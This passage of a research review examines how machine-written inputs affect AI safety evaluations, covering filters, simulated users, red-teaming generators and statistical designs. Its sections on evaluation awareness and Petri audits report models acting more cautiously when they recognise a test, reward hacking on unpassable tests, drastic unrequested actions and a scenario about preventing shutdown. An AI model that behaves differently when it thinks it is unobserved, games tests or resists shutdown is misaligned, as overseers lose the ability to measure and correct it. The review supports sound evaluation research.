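The filter caught nearly as many harmful requests in the public datasets, but it flagged a third of the harmless ones. The change of generator may not be the cause. AgentDoG1.5-FG, the best rival on both benchmarks, flagged about 20% of harmless requests on the team's own benchmark and about 73% on the public datasets, so the harmless requests in the public datasets were probably just harder. Many seem to be extracts from attack datasets that a panel of models judged harmless. The team's own benchmark came from the same kind of pipeline as the training data, so it did not test the filter on held-out generators. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results on it may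 be inflated.

The paper's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, don't show whether the variety of generators helped. One compares requests written from scratch with requests based on earlier examples, but all 74 models contributed to both. Another extends the filter to new kinds of harm. Testing the effect of variety would require training filters on equal amounts of text from, say, one, ten and 74 generators, then testing each filter on text from generators not used to train any of them.

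The remaining ablation gives some reason for doubt. Li and colleagues added small classifiers trained on their data to Llama Guard 3, an older filter from Meta. On their own benchmark, the share of harmful requests caught rose by 42 percentage points and the share of harmless requests flagged rose by 21. On the public datasets, the increases were 10 and 13 points. The classifiers made Llama Guard much better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones on the team's benchmark, but on the public datasets they mostly made it flag more requests of both kinds.

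## Do machine-written tests predict behaviour on inputs from real people?

People are the most important source of inputs for any model that will serve the public. If P stands for the inputs that people send, the error of a test written by generator G is R(M, G) − R(M, P). Comparing generators can't measure this error, because two generators could share habits that people lack and so produce results that agree but are both wrong.

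Outside safety, machine-written tests often rank systems in roughly the same order as real data, but the scores can be very different. Direct comparisons are rarer in safety, and they are also complicated by targets that may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Level and ranking on language tasks

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) compared synthetic and real tests of three tasks: detecting what a user wants, rating how similar two sentences are, and finding names in a text. Six models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral families, all now superseded, wrote the synthetic tests after seeing a few real examples. The same six models took both kinds of test.

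The team reported the average squared difference between a model's scores on synthetic and real data. The square root of that average gives a typical gap between the two scores, most of which run from 0 to 1. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order. These results use scores averaged over all six generators' tests.

| Test | Typical gap in score | Rank correlation |
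|---|---|---|
| User intent, 7 categories | under 0.07 | 0.94 |
| User intent, 17 categories | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of headlines | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Names in literary texts | under 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Names in political texts | 0.14 | 0.20 |

On the task with 17 categories of intent, the synthetic tests ranked the models in almost the same order as real inputs did, but the models' scores differed by about a quarter of the scale. For names in literary texts, the scores were close but the ranking was mediocre.

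Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to the difficulty of finding names, which requires several predictions per text. However, the 0.20 is for a score that gives credit for partly correct names. On the same political texts, a score for the type of name gave a correlation of 0.94. Also, with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so neither the 0.83 nor the 0.20 is reliable.

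*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) looked only at how models rank, with up to 22 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 prompts and graded the responses. In English, the resulting ranking agreed on 85.7% of pairs of models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people write their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers. When Claude graded responses to real prompts from the site instead, agreement was 90.5%. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so the ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's on 33 pairs with machine-written prompts and on 22 with real ones. The real prompts had an advantage because they came from the same site as the human ranking.

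Agreement with the human ranking depended on which model wrote the prompts. With Claude as the judge, it ranged from 75.3% on prompts by Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% on Claude's own. Prompts by a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters did better than Llama's, so size was a poor guide to quality. Using a wider range of topics, difficulty levels and imagined writers raised agreement by over six points, while increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 500 raised it by about 2.5. In the SILENCER experiments on mathematics and other capability tests, mixing generators and correcting their labels also brought results closer to those of human-written tests.

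### Generators fitted to real data

Synthetic data predicted both level and ranking well in a study where the generator was trained on the real test set. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) used tables of medical and financial records. Such tables often contain only a few people from a minority group, which makes the measured accuracy for that group very noisy. The generator produced many more rows for these small groups.

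For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and age, the average error in estimated performance fell from 20.3 using only the real rows to 11.9 using synthetic rows. The generator could use patterns from the rest of the table, although it had no new information about these groups. Even if the resulting estimate is slightly biased, it can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one based on two or three people.

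Van Breugel and colleagues also used data on cancer patients in the United States to predict how well several models would perform on patients in the United Kingdom. They gave the generator a few facts about the British patients, such as their ages, and it filled in the rest based on the American data. The average error of the predictions was 0.023, compared with 0.258 for the unchanged American test set, and the models were ranked correctly on the synthetic data. The method assumes that the known facts relate to everything else in the same way in both countries. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that it may fail with only a handful of real rows to learn from.

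A chat model that writes a safety test from a list of topics has usually not been fitted to the people who will use the target model. *Synthetic Data for Model Selection* (2023) offers a partial remedy from image classification. It adjusts the errors measured on synthetic images to match those on real ones, which made the synthetic images much more useful for choosing between models.

Variety also matters in face recognition. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), the synthetic collections that agreed best with real benchmarks had more diverse pictures and identities that were easy to tell apart. The worst collection, ControlFace10k, had almost no separation between different people's faces, so it could hardly test recognition. A similar failure in tests of AI agents would be a task whose supposed solution does not work. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking such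 tests, therefore has separate measures for whether each synthetic example is valid and how closely the set resembles real data.

### Simulated and real customers

Tests of AI agents often use a model to play the customer, much as an auditor plays the user in a safety test. Two studies used people instead on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles retail or airline requests and is graded automatically on whether it succeeds.

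In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then gave people 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were set by how many times, from 0 to 5, the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The simulated success rate on these tasks therefore averaged 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants. These averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The gap at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks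 with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the team selected them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of five failures in a row, so a group of tasks with no successes will include some that failed by chance. That explanation doesn't work well for the 60% tasks, where good and bad luck should roughly balance.

The agent's success rate also depended on who took part. It was 50.6% with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. This 11-point difference is larger than the 9-point difference between simulators. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for the second group, with an average gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first, so a claim that a test predicts behaviour with real users has to specify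 which users.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to supply order numbers and other details early, so the agent had less to find out. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the participants made some of its behaviour more human, but on a set of 50 tasks it increased the average gap in success rates from 0.18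 to 0.29.

Some of the remaining gap is normal variation between people. The team recruited three separate groups of participants. Compared at each level of difficulty, the agent's success rates with different groups differed by 0.081 on average. The equivalent gap between people and simulators was 0.096 for GPT-4o but 0.172 for GPT-5.1. The best simulators predicted the success rate nearly as well as another group of people did, even though the simulators wrote quite differently from people.

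Neither study can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with real people. An agent that is unusually good at dealing with vague or irritated customers might lose its advantage with polite, well-organised ones. In a safety test, it isn't clear in advance whether a simulated user who is too polite and explains too much makes the target look safer or less safe.

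### Does a higher failure rate mean better coverage?

*NodeSyn* gives one of the few direct comparisons of human-written and machine-written safety prompts. Rashid and colleagues report that their generated prompts caused up to five times as many failures as human-written ones, though that figure is for one of four targets on one of two subjects. The table shows the failure rates for human-written prompts and for prompts from the full *NodeSyn* pipeline.

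| Target | Self-harm, human | Self-harm, *NodeSyn* | Medical, human | Medical, *NodeSyn* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.92% | 25.49% | 20.28% | 26.74% |
| Model B | 8.93% | 15.88% | 31.80% | 32.29% |
| Model C | 1.93% | 9.89% | 17.51% | 31.25% |
| Model D | 4.76% | 14.62% | 24.88% | 28.82% |

Averaged over the four targets, the failure rate on self-harm roughly doubled, from 7.9% with human-written prompts to 16.5% with *NodeSyn* prompts. On medical advice it rose by about a quarter, from 23.6% to 29.8%. Machine authorship alone doesn't explain the increase, because prompts that a model wrote without the *NodeSyn* pipeline had lower average failure rates than the human-written ones, at 5.1% on self-harm and 6.5% on medical advice.

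On self-harm, the targets ranked in the same order on the human-written questions as on those from *NodeSyn*. On medical advice, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 1/3, because Model C was safest on one set and second worst on the other. But the published percentages are consistent with 217 human-written questions and 288 from *NodeSyn*. With 288 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two targets is about 7 points. All four targets scored within 6 points of each other on the *NodeSyn* questions, so that set couldn't reliably rank them.

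The higher rates could mean that *NodeSyn* covers dangerous situations that the human writers missed. Some evidence for this is that moderation filters judged more of its prompts safe than of the human-written ones, perhaps because their dangers are less obvious. One filter judged 56.35% of the *NodeSyn* self-harm prompts safe, compared with 13.69% of the human-written ones. A target may refuse an explicit request and still give risky information in reply to an indirect one. But when Rashid and colleagues read the prompts, they found both the *NodeSyn* and the human-written ones more implicit than the generic machine-written ones, and they reported no such difference between the *NodeSyn* and human-written prompts.

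The failure rates could also be higher because the prompts cover different users and topics. *NodeSyn* builds its prompts from detailed topics, social groups and types of user. Most of the failures on medical advice came from questions about malpractice liability and emergency protocols. On self-harm, questions in which a researcher asked about the severity of injuries were one of the main sources of Model B's failures. Perhaps few ordinary users ask such questions. Any medical answer without a disclaimer counted as a failure, though a missing disclaimer seems less serious in an answer about liability than in one about a drug dose.

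Both explanations are probably partly right, and the overall rates can't separate them. A study would have to sort both sets of prompts by kind of request and compare failure rates within each kind. If the *NodeSyn* prompts had a higher failure rate on the same kinds of request, that would suggest *NodeSyn* writes harder versions of them. Failures on kinds of request that appear only in *NodeSyn* would show wider coverage. Estimating the failure rate in deployment would also require data on how often users make each kind of request. The human-written prompts don't provide that, because they came from published benchmarks, not a sample of real users.

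The size of the increase also depends on the judge. The main judge, a language model, found more than three times as many failures on *NodeSyn*'s self-harm prompts as on the generic machine-written ones. A moderation filter showed almost no difference on the same kind of data (4.21% and 4.16%). Rashid and colleagues argue that the filters miss subtle harm. Their human reviewers found that the main judge was wrong in 8.57% of 700 sampled cases, so it was fairly accurate overall. That figure does not show whether its errors were equally common for each source of prompts.

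### Targets that recognise a test

Machine-written inputs can also mislead by looking like a test. A target that recognises the test (evaluation awareness) may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Suppose a target model misbehaves in 20% of the conversations it identifies as real and 2% of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 90% of a generator's conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of them. With real users who raise the same topics, the rate could be close to 20%. Reweighting the topics would not correct this error, because they already match, and neither would adding a second generator whose conversations were just as easy to recognise.

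In this example, cutting recognition from 90% to 45% would raise the measured rate from 3.8% to 11.9%. Developers can look for such a rise by making their tests more realistic. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tried two ways of doing this, with two auditors. The auditor had to redo any action that a classifier flagged as implausible, and researchers rewrote the seeds by hand. On Claude models, the classifier reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. This measure counts only cases in which the target's output states that it may be in a test, so it misses unstated suspicion.

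Most targets misbehaved about as often as before. This is some evidence against an effect as strong as the one in the example, at least for the kind of awareness that models express. Several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. But when Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the more realistic audits had made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some targets missed them. Making the audits more realistic had also changed their content, so comparing results before and after doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

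### Making coding audits more realistic

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor codebases and tool definitions from real software work, along with the standing instructions that real products give their models. Without these materials, the auditor has to invent its own, which often reveal that the scenario is a test.

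To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one transcript of an audit and one of real use and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the audit. It would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. In 50 audits for reward hacking, the target was asked to fix a bug but faced a test it could not pass honestly. The real materials raised the win rate in these audits from 4.6% to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge.

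The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly in the realistic audits. It would probably have risen if awareness of the audit had been suppressing the behaviour. But with 50 audits in each condition and a rate near 50%, a change would have to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a conversation is real, and a win rate of 32.8% may reflect much less certainty than that.

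Realistic materials helped less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the real materials. Rewriting the seed raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%.

More natural wording also had a limited effect in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*. The researchers built generators that imitate the prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and let the auditor use one of them to write its messages. The win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the win rate for whole conversations did not improve.

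The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the new tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still objected to overly neat stories and overly harmful subjects. The neat stories are a real difference, because the judge rarely made that complaint about genuine conversations. The objection to harmful subjects is partly mistaken, since both studies found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real users' harmful conversations for tests. A target with the same tendency might behave more cautiously with some real users too, so a perfectly realistic test would not need to remove all suspicion.

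### How reliable is the realism win rate?

The measure behind these results depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon showed two judges the same pairs of transcripts in both orders. Both were more likely to call an audit real when it came second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5.

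When the judges scored transcripts one at a time, every real transcript got a higher average realism score than every audit, which implies a win rate of 0% for the audits. When the same judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the win rates were 28% to 45% (Sonnet) and 4.4% to 7% (Opus). A target normally sees one conversation with nothing to compare it to, so the individual scores may better reflect its situation.

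The improvement from 4.6% to 32.8% may still hold despite the order effect, since the same judge assessed both versions of the audit, but the effect makes the final figure hard to interpret. When Menon gave the auditor the same kind of real materials in scenarios about shutdown and scheming, Opus 4.5 identified the audit in all 50 comparisons of a pilot run, even with the audit in the favoured second place. A win rate near 33% with Sonnet as the judge therefore doesn't show that a more capable target would be fooled a third of the time.

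### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid many of these problems by building tests from what their users have already written. OpenAI's version, called deployment simulation, takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. Graders then look for new kinds of failure and estimate how often each will occur after release. Once the model is in use, the company can check these estimates directly against the failure rates in live conversations.

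*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that when a developer tests on real conversations, coverage depends only on whether the sample is large enough and whether the graders can find the misbehaviour in it. A developer needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The paper also says that real conversations lack most of the cues that reveal a test.

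The users' messages were responses to the older model, so the method can't show how those users would have reacted to the new one. A live auditor does not have this limitation. If the new model tends to encourage a user's mistaken belief a little more at every turn, replacing a single reply will show only one step of that process.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat could stand in for them. It had five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations. It then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with those from recent private traffic. There are good reasons to expect differences. People who agreed to share their conversations may have avoided sensitive subjects, and chatbot use has changed since many of the conversations took place.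 Even when people write every input, a failure rate measured on one group's conversations may not hold for another's.

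## How should an evaluation be designed so that its result does not rest on one generator?

Few testers can access private conversations, so most will keep using generated inputs. To avoid relying on one generator, they can have several generators write inputs from the same seeds, then test every target on every set of inputs. This crossed design also lets them measure how much the choice of generator affects the results, which they can't do with any number of inputs from a single generator.

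### A crossed design

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the seeds, the instructions to the generators, the number of attempts per seed and the judge.
2. Choose several generators from different developers, and keep one of them back while adjusting the instructions, filters and judge.
3. Have each generator write at least two separate sets of inputs from the same seeds.
4. Check that the inputs still match their seeds, and count the ones that don't.
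5. Run every target on every set.
6. Report the failure rate for each combination of generator and target before averaging anything.
7. Predict each generator's results from the others' results, and compare the predictions with the measured rates.

The inputs from the held-out generator in step 2 show whether the tester's adjustments suit only the generators used to make them.

A crossed test does not need more responses than an ordinary one. If four generators each write two sets of 250 inputs and five targets respond to every input, the test produces 10,000 responses, the same number as when one generator writes all 2,000 inputs. The extra work is mostly setting up the generators and checking what they write.

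Skipping the check in step 4 can make a target look safe. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a success rate of zero on some harmful goals because the process that prepared the prompts had changed the goals' details.

The judge should come from a different model family than the generators and targets. Slater and colleagues used a panel of three open models from families that had no other role in their study, after their first choice, Claude Sonnet 5, refused too often. In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft project, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tested three models for deception in conversation and had the same three models judge the transcripts. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked itself as the most honest, while Grok 4.3 passed at least 95% of every model's conversations.

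With auditors, step 5 is only approximate, because each target's replies change what the auditor writes next. For this reason, Slater and colleagues analyzed each pair of auditor and target as a separate condition. The tester can give every auditor the same seeds and repeat each combination several times.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more generators

Suppose a target's failure rate averages 20% over all the generators a tester might have used, and varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the tester uses k generators and n prompts in total, split equally, the standard error of the estimated average is

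√[σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n].

Here σ is the standard deviation between generators and p is the average failure rate. If the tester instead wants to predict the failure rate on a single new generator's inputs, the error is larger, because the new generator will differ from the average too:

√[σ² + σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n].

These are the errors for four designs, in percentage points.

| Design | Average over generators | One new generator |
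|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts from one generator | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| 50,000 prompts from one generator | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 500 prompts from four generators | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 50,000 prompts from four generators | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts from one generator lowers the error in the average by only 0.2 points, because the σ²/k term does not depend on n. Spreading the original 500 prompts over four generators nearly halves that error. The error for one new generator cannot fall below 8 points, even with unlimited prompts and generators.

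The usual margin of error leaves out σ. With 500 prompts, the margin is 3.5 points, and the interval around one generator's result would include the true average only about 33% of the time. With 50,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to 0.35 points, and the interval would include the true average about 3.5% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found the same pattern in simulations of judges and prompt wording, where ordinary 95% intervals became less reliable as the number of test items grew.

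Psychologists have known this mistake since 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind it, in which two experimenters compare people's results on nouns and verbs, each using a different fixed list of words. One finds a significantly higher result for nouns and the other for verbs. Testing more people would not resolve the disagreement, because each result may hold only for the words on that list. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) notes that researchers now handle this with mixed-effects models, which estimate how much results vary between words as well as between people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns of a similar error in psychology studies that treat many outputs from one language model as independent participants.

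*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals are wider for the population, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. If one generator wrote every question, though, the data can support conclusions only about that generator's questions.

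More prompts also can't make up for a generator that never writes the relevant kind of input. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 458 prompts produce no failures, the odds that the true failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of ten. The calculation assumes roughly independent prompts, but prompts from one generator may all miss the same weakness.

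Suppose a target fails on 1% of the inputs from half of all generators and on none from the other half. A tester who picks one generator at random has about a 50% chance of seeing no failures, whether that generator writes 500 prompts or 50,000. With 125 prompts from each of four randomly chosen generators, the chance of seeing no failures is 17%.

### An experiment with eight generators

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) used a crossed design in which two target models both answered questions from eight generators. The generators and targets have all since been superseded. The study tested faithfulness (whether an answer stays true to a given passage), not safety. Each generator wrote three questions about each of 500 passages, so each failure rate comes from 1,500 answers. Three models judged the answers by majority vote.

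| Generator | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.47% | 1.67% | −0.80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.53% | 2.20% | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.20% | 2.93% | −1.27 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.93% | 4.33% | −0.60 |
| Command R | 5.60% | 5.40% | −0.20 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 7.47% | 6.67% | −0.80 |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.67% | 7.33% | +0.66 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10.27% | 13.00% | +2.73 |

The 70B target's failure rate ranged from 1.67% to 13.00% when only the generator changed. Its average was 5.4%, and only two of its eight published 95% intervals include that average. The standard deviation between generators was 2.6 percentage points for the 8B target and 3.7 for the 70B target, while the sampling error in each rate was about 0.6 points.

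The difference between the two targets varied much less across generators, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, part of which is sampling error. Six generators made the 8B model look worse and two made the 70B model look worse, but the average difference was less than 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The two targets are effectively tied, so which one looks worse with a given generator is weak evidence about that generator.

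Step 7 of the procedure summarizes these results by predicting each generator's failure rate from the average of the other seven. The typical error is 2.8 percentage points for the 8B target and 3.9 for the 70B target, which is large for rates that average about 5.5%. The largest error is for Phi-3.5 mini on the 70B target, where the predicted rate was 4.4% and the measured rate was 13.0%.

The prediction improves if the tester has run the held-out generator on the other target. The 8B target's failure rate on inputs from Phi-3.5 mini was 5.4 points above its average for the other generators. Adding this difference to 4.4% gives a prediction of 9.8% for the 70B target. With this adjustment, the typical error over all eight generators falls to 1.4 points for both targets. Testers can therefore learn a good deal about how a new generator will affect many targets by running it on a few of them.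 But a new generator may affect two targets from the same family more similarly than it affects targets from different companies.

The judges limit what this experiment can show. All three also served as generators, and one was also a target. Compared with GPT-4o's labels, majority voting had an F1 of only 0.325, so many of the answers it counted as failures may have been faithful. The 70B model's failure rate ranged from 0.15% to 18.72% depending on which single judge scored the same answers, a wider range than changing the generator produced.

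### How many generators are enough?

The formulas above treat σ as known, but a tester has to estimate it from the generators in the test. If four generators' true failure rates have an observed standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 4.5 to 30. With eight generators it runs from about 5 to 16. Kishore (2026) warns of similar imprecision in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters. In the tutorial's simulated data, three models gave an estimated variance of 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

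This uncertainty also widens the margin of error for the average failure rate. With four generators and 500 prompts, the margin would be 8.6 points if σ were known. The margin rises to about 14 points when the tester has to estimate σ from the four results, so the report would have to give the average as 20% plus or minus 14 points.

A simpler method makes no assumption about how rates are distributed across generators. If k generators and a new one are all random draws from the same population, the new generator's rate is equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 rates. It therefore falls between the lowest and highest of the first k with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1), ignoring sampling error. That is 60% for four generators and 78% for eight. Reaching 95% would take 39 generators, more than almost any tester will use.

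Real generators are not random draws, and models of one family may share habits. If the failure rates from any two generators of a family have a correlation of ρ, then k of them are worth only

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent generators. With ρ = 0.5, four generators from one family are worth 1.6 independent ones, and the standard error of 4.4 points in the example rises to 6.6. The experiment by Alotaibi and colleagues included two generators each from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. Their failure rates imply a ρ of about 0.7 on the 8B target and 0.5 on the 70B target. Three families are too few for a reliable estimate, but the figures suggest that a second model from the same family adds much less than a model from another one. Even different developers may not be enough, since Desai and colleagues found that detectors mistook text by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude's.

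A tester can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. If a regulator names four generators as the official test, variation among generators outside that group no longer matters. The standard error in the example then falls to about 1.8 points, the sampling error of 500 prompts. Kishore accepts treating the models as fixed in this way, as long as the report limits its conclusions to those models. A developer who wants to know how a target will respond to inputs from other generators can't use the smaller figure.

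The best use of a budget depends on where most of the variation comes from, which a small crossed pilot can show before the main test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used such a pilot for a safety benchmark where judges were the main source of variation. It projected that three judges and three versions of the judging prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Adding more prompt versions and eight repeats of everything would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

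### Comparing rankings with re-runs

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their test set with fresh prompts from the same generator and found that rankings can change. A tester who changed the generator without such a re-run might wrongly attribute every reversal in the rankings to the new generator.

Each generator should write at least two sets, so that the tester can compare agreement within generators to agreement between them. With four generators and two sets each, the tester can calculate tau for four pairs of sets from the same generator and 24 pairs from different generators. If tau averages 0.90 within generators and 0.88 between them, changing the generator hardly affects the ranking, but if the averages are 0.90 and 0.60, it affects the ranking substantially.

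A permutation test can check whether such a gap is due to chance. Eight sets can be divided into four pairs in 105 ways. If the generator made no difference, the division that pairs sets from the same generator would have a 1 in 105 chance of giving the highest average tau within pairs. With three generators there are only 15 ways, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Showing that the generator affects the ranking at the usual 5% level therefore requires at least four generators, or more than two sets from each.

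### Mixing, paraphrasing and selecting inputs

Mixing inputs from several generators is the remedy that takes the least extra work, because it need not increase the number of responses. The SILENCER experiments showed that it also dilutes self-bias. The tester should still record which generator wrote each input. Otherwise, if four generators contribute equally and the target fails on 10% of all inputs, the tester can't tell whether it fails on 10% of each generator's inputs or on 40% of one generator's and none of the others'.

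The mix also changes when some generators refuse to write certain inputs, because the least restricted generators then write most of the inputs on the most dangerous subjects. Setting a quota for each generator and seed keeps the comparison fair, but it may mean dropping seeds that one generator refuses, and these are often the most important. Reporting those seeds separately, and naming the generators that wrote inputs for them, keeps the evidence without distorting the comparison.

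Having another model paraphrase every input removes some of each generator's style but adds the paraphraser's own. If one model rewrites the inputs from all the generators, the failure rates for different generators may move closer together just because the inputs now share that model's style. That agreement would not show that the results hold for inputs in other styles. Paraphrasing can also change what an input asks for, as it did with some of the indirect questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

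Paraphrasing is more useful as an experiment than as a correction. The tester can run the original and paraphrased versions of each input. If two generators' failure rates differ on the originals but not on the paraphrased versions, style probably caused the difference. If the gap remains, the two sets of inputs more likely contain different requests.

Selecting the most varied inputs can reduce repetition, and it lowered self-bias in the translation tests by Xu and colleagues. But selection can't add kinds of input that the generator never wrote, and the failure rate then describes the selected inputs rather than the generator's usual ones. Training a generator to write more varied attacks can increase variety further, though less reliably. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that a reward for diversity sometimes produced more varied attacks that succeeded on more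 unfamiliar goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed into very poor generators.

Kaur explains why the generators that elicit the highest failure rates from targets may be the wrong ones for judging whether a target is safe. Suppose a generator succeeds against 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new target, the odds that the target is safe rise ninefold. For a generator that succeeds against 90% of unsafe targets and 85% of safe ones, the same failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

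### Anchoring the test to human-written inputs

Agreement between generators can't reveal a bias they all share. Kishore simulated model ratings with a shared bias towards longer texts. The combined ratings still correlated at 0.88 with human ratings and passed every usual check of agreement. The bias appeared only when the gap between model and human ratings was separately compared with text length. Generators may similarly all write more politely than people do, and adding more generators would not correct this.

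The simplest check is to also give every target a small set of inputs written by people. With 200 inputs and a failure rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish targets with similar failure rates, but narrow enough to show when a generated test's result is far off.

Prediction-powered inference combines a small, reliable sample with a large, less reliable one. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) describes the standard form, in which a model predicts labels for a large set of real data and a small set with correct labels shows how far off the predictions are on average. In a safety test, people can label a few hundred responses, and the tester can use their labels to correct the judge's failure rate on the rest. The result still depends on the generator, because the correction does not change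 the inputs.

To correct for the generator as well, the tester needs matched pairs, in which a person and the generator each write an input from the same seed. The estimated failure rate on human inputs is then

(failure rate on N generated inputs) + (average difference, human minus generated, over m pairs).

The seeds for the N generated inputs must come from the same source as the seeds for the pairs. The first part of the estimate is precise because N is large, and the second part removes the generator's average error, however large that error is.

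Whether this is more precise than using the human inputs alone depends on how often the target fails on both inputs in a pair. Suppose both failure rates are 20%, with 200 pairs and 5,000 further generated inputs. The 200 human inputs alone give a standard error of 2.8 points. If results within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, about the same as 450 human inputs would give. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the generated inputs add nothing. At 0.3, it rises to 3.4 points, which is worse than using the human inputs alone. The correlation may well be low in practice, because Zhou and colleagues found that changing the form of requests often changed which ones produced failures.

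When a test has no human-written inputs, Tan and Zrnic propose using past tasks that have both real and synthetic data. The researcher measures the gap between the real and synthetic results on each past task, then widens the interval around the new result to allow for gaps of that size. They tried this on survey questions that a GPT model answered in the role of American voters, with 33 questions from an earlier survey as the past tasks. Intervals calculated as if the model's answers were real were too narrow and badly biased. The widened intervals included the true values at about the intended rate of 85%.

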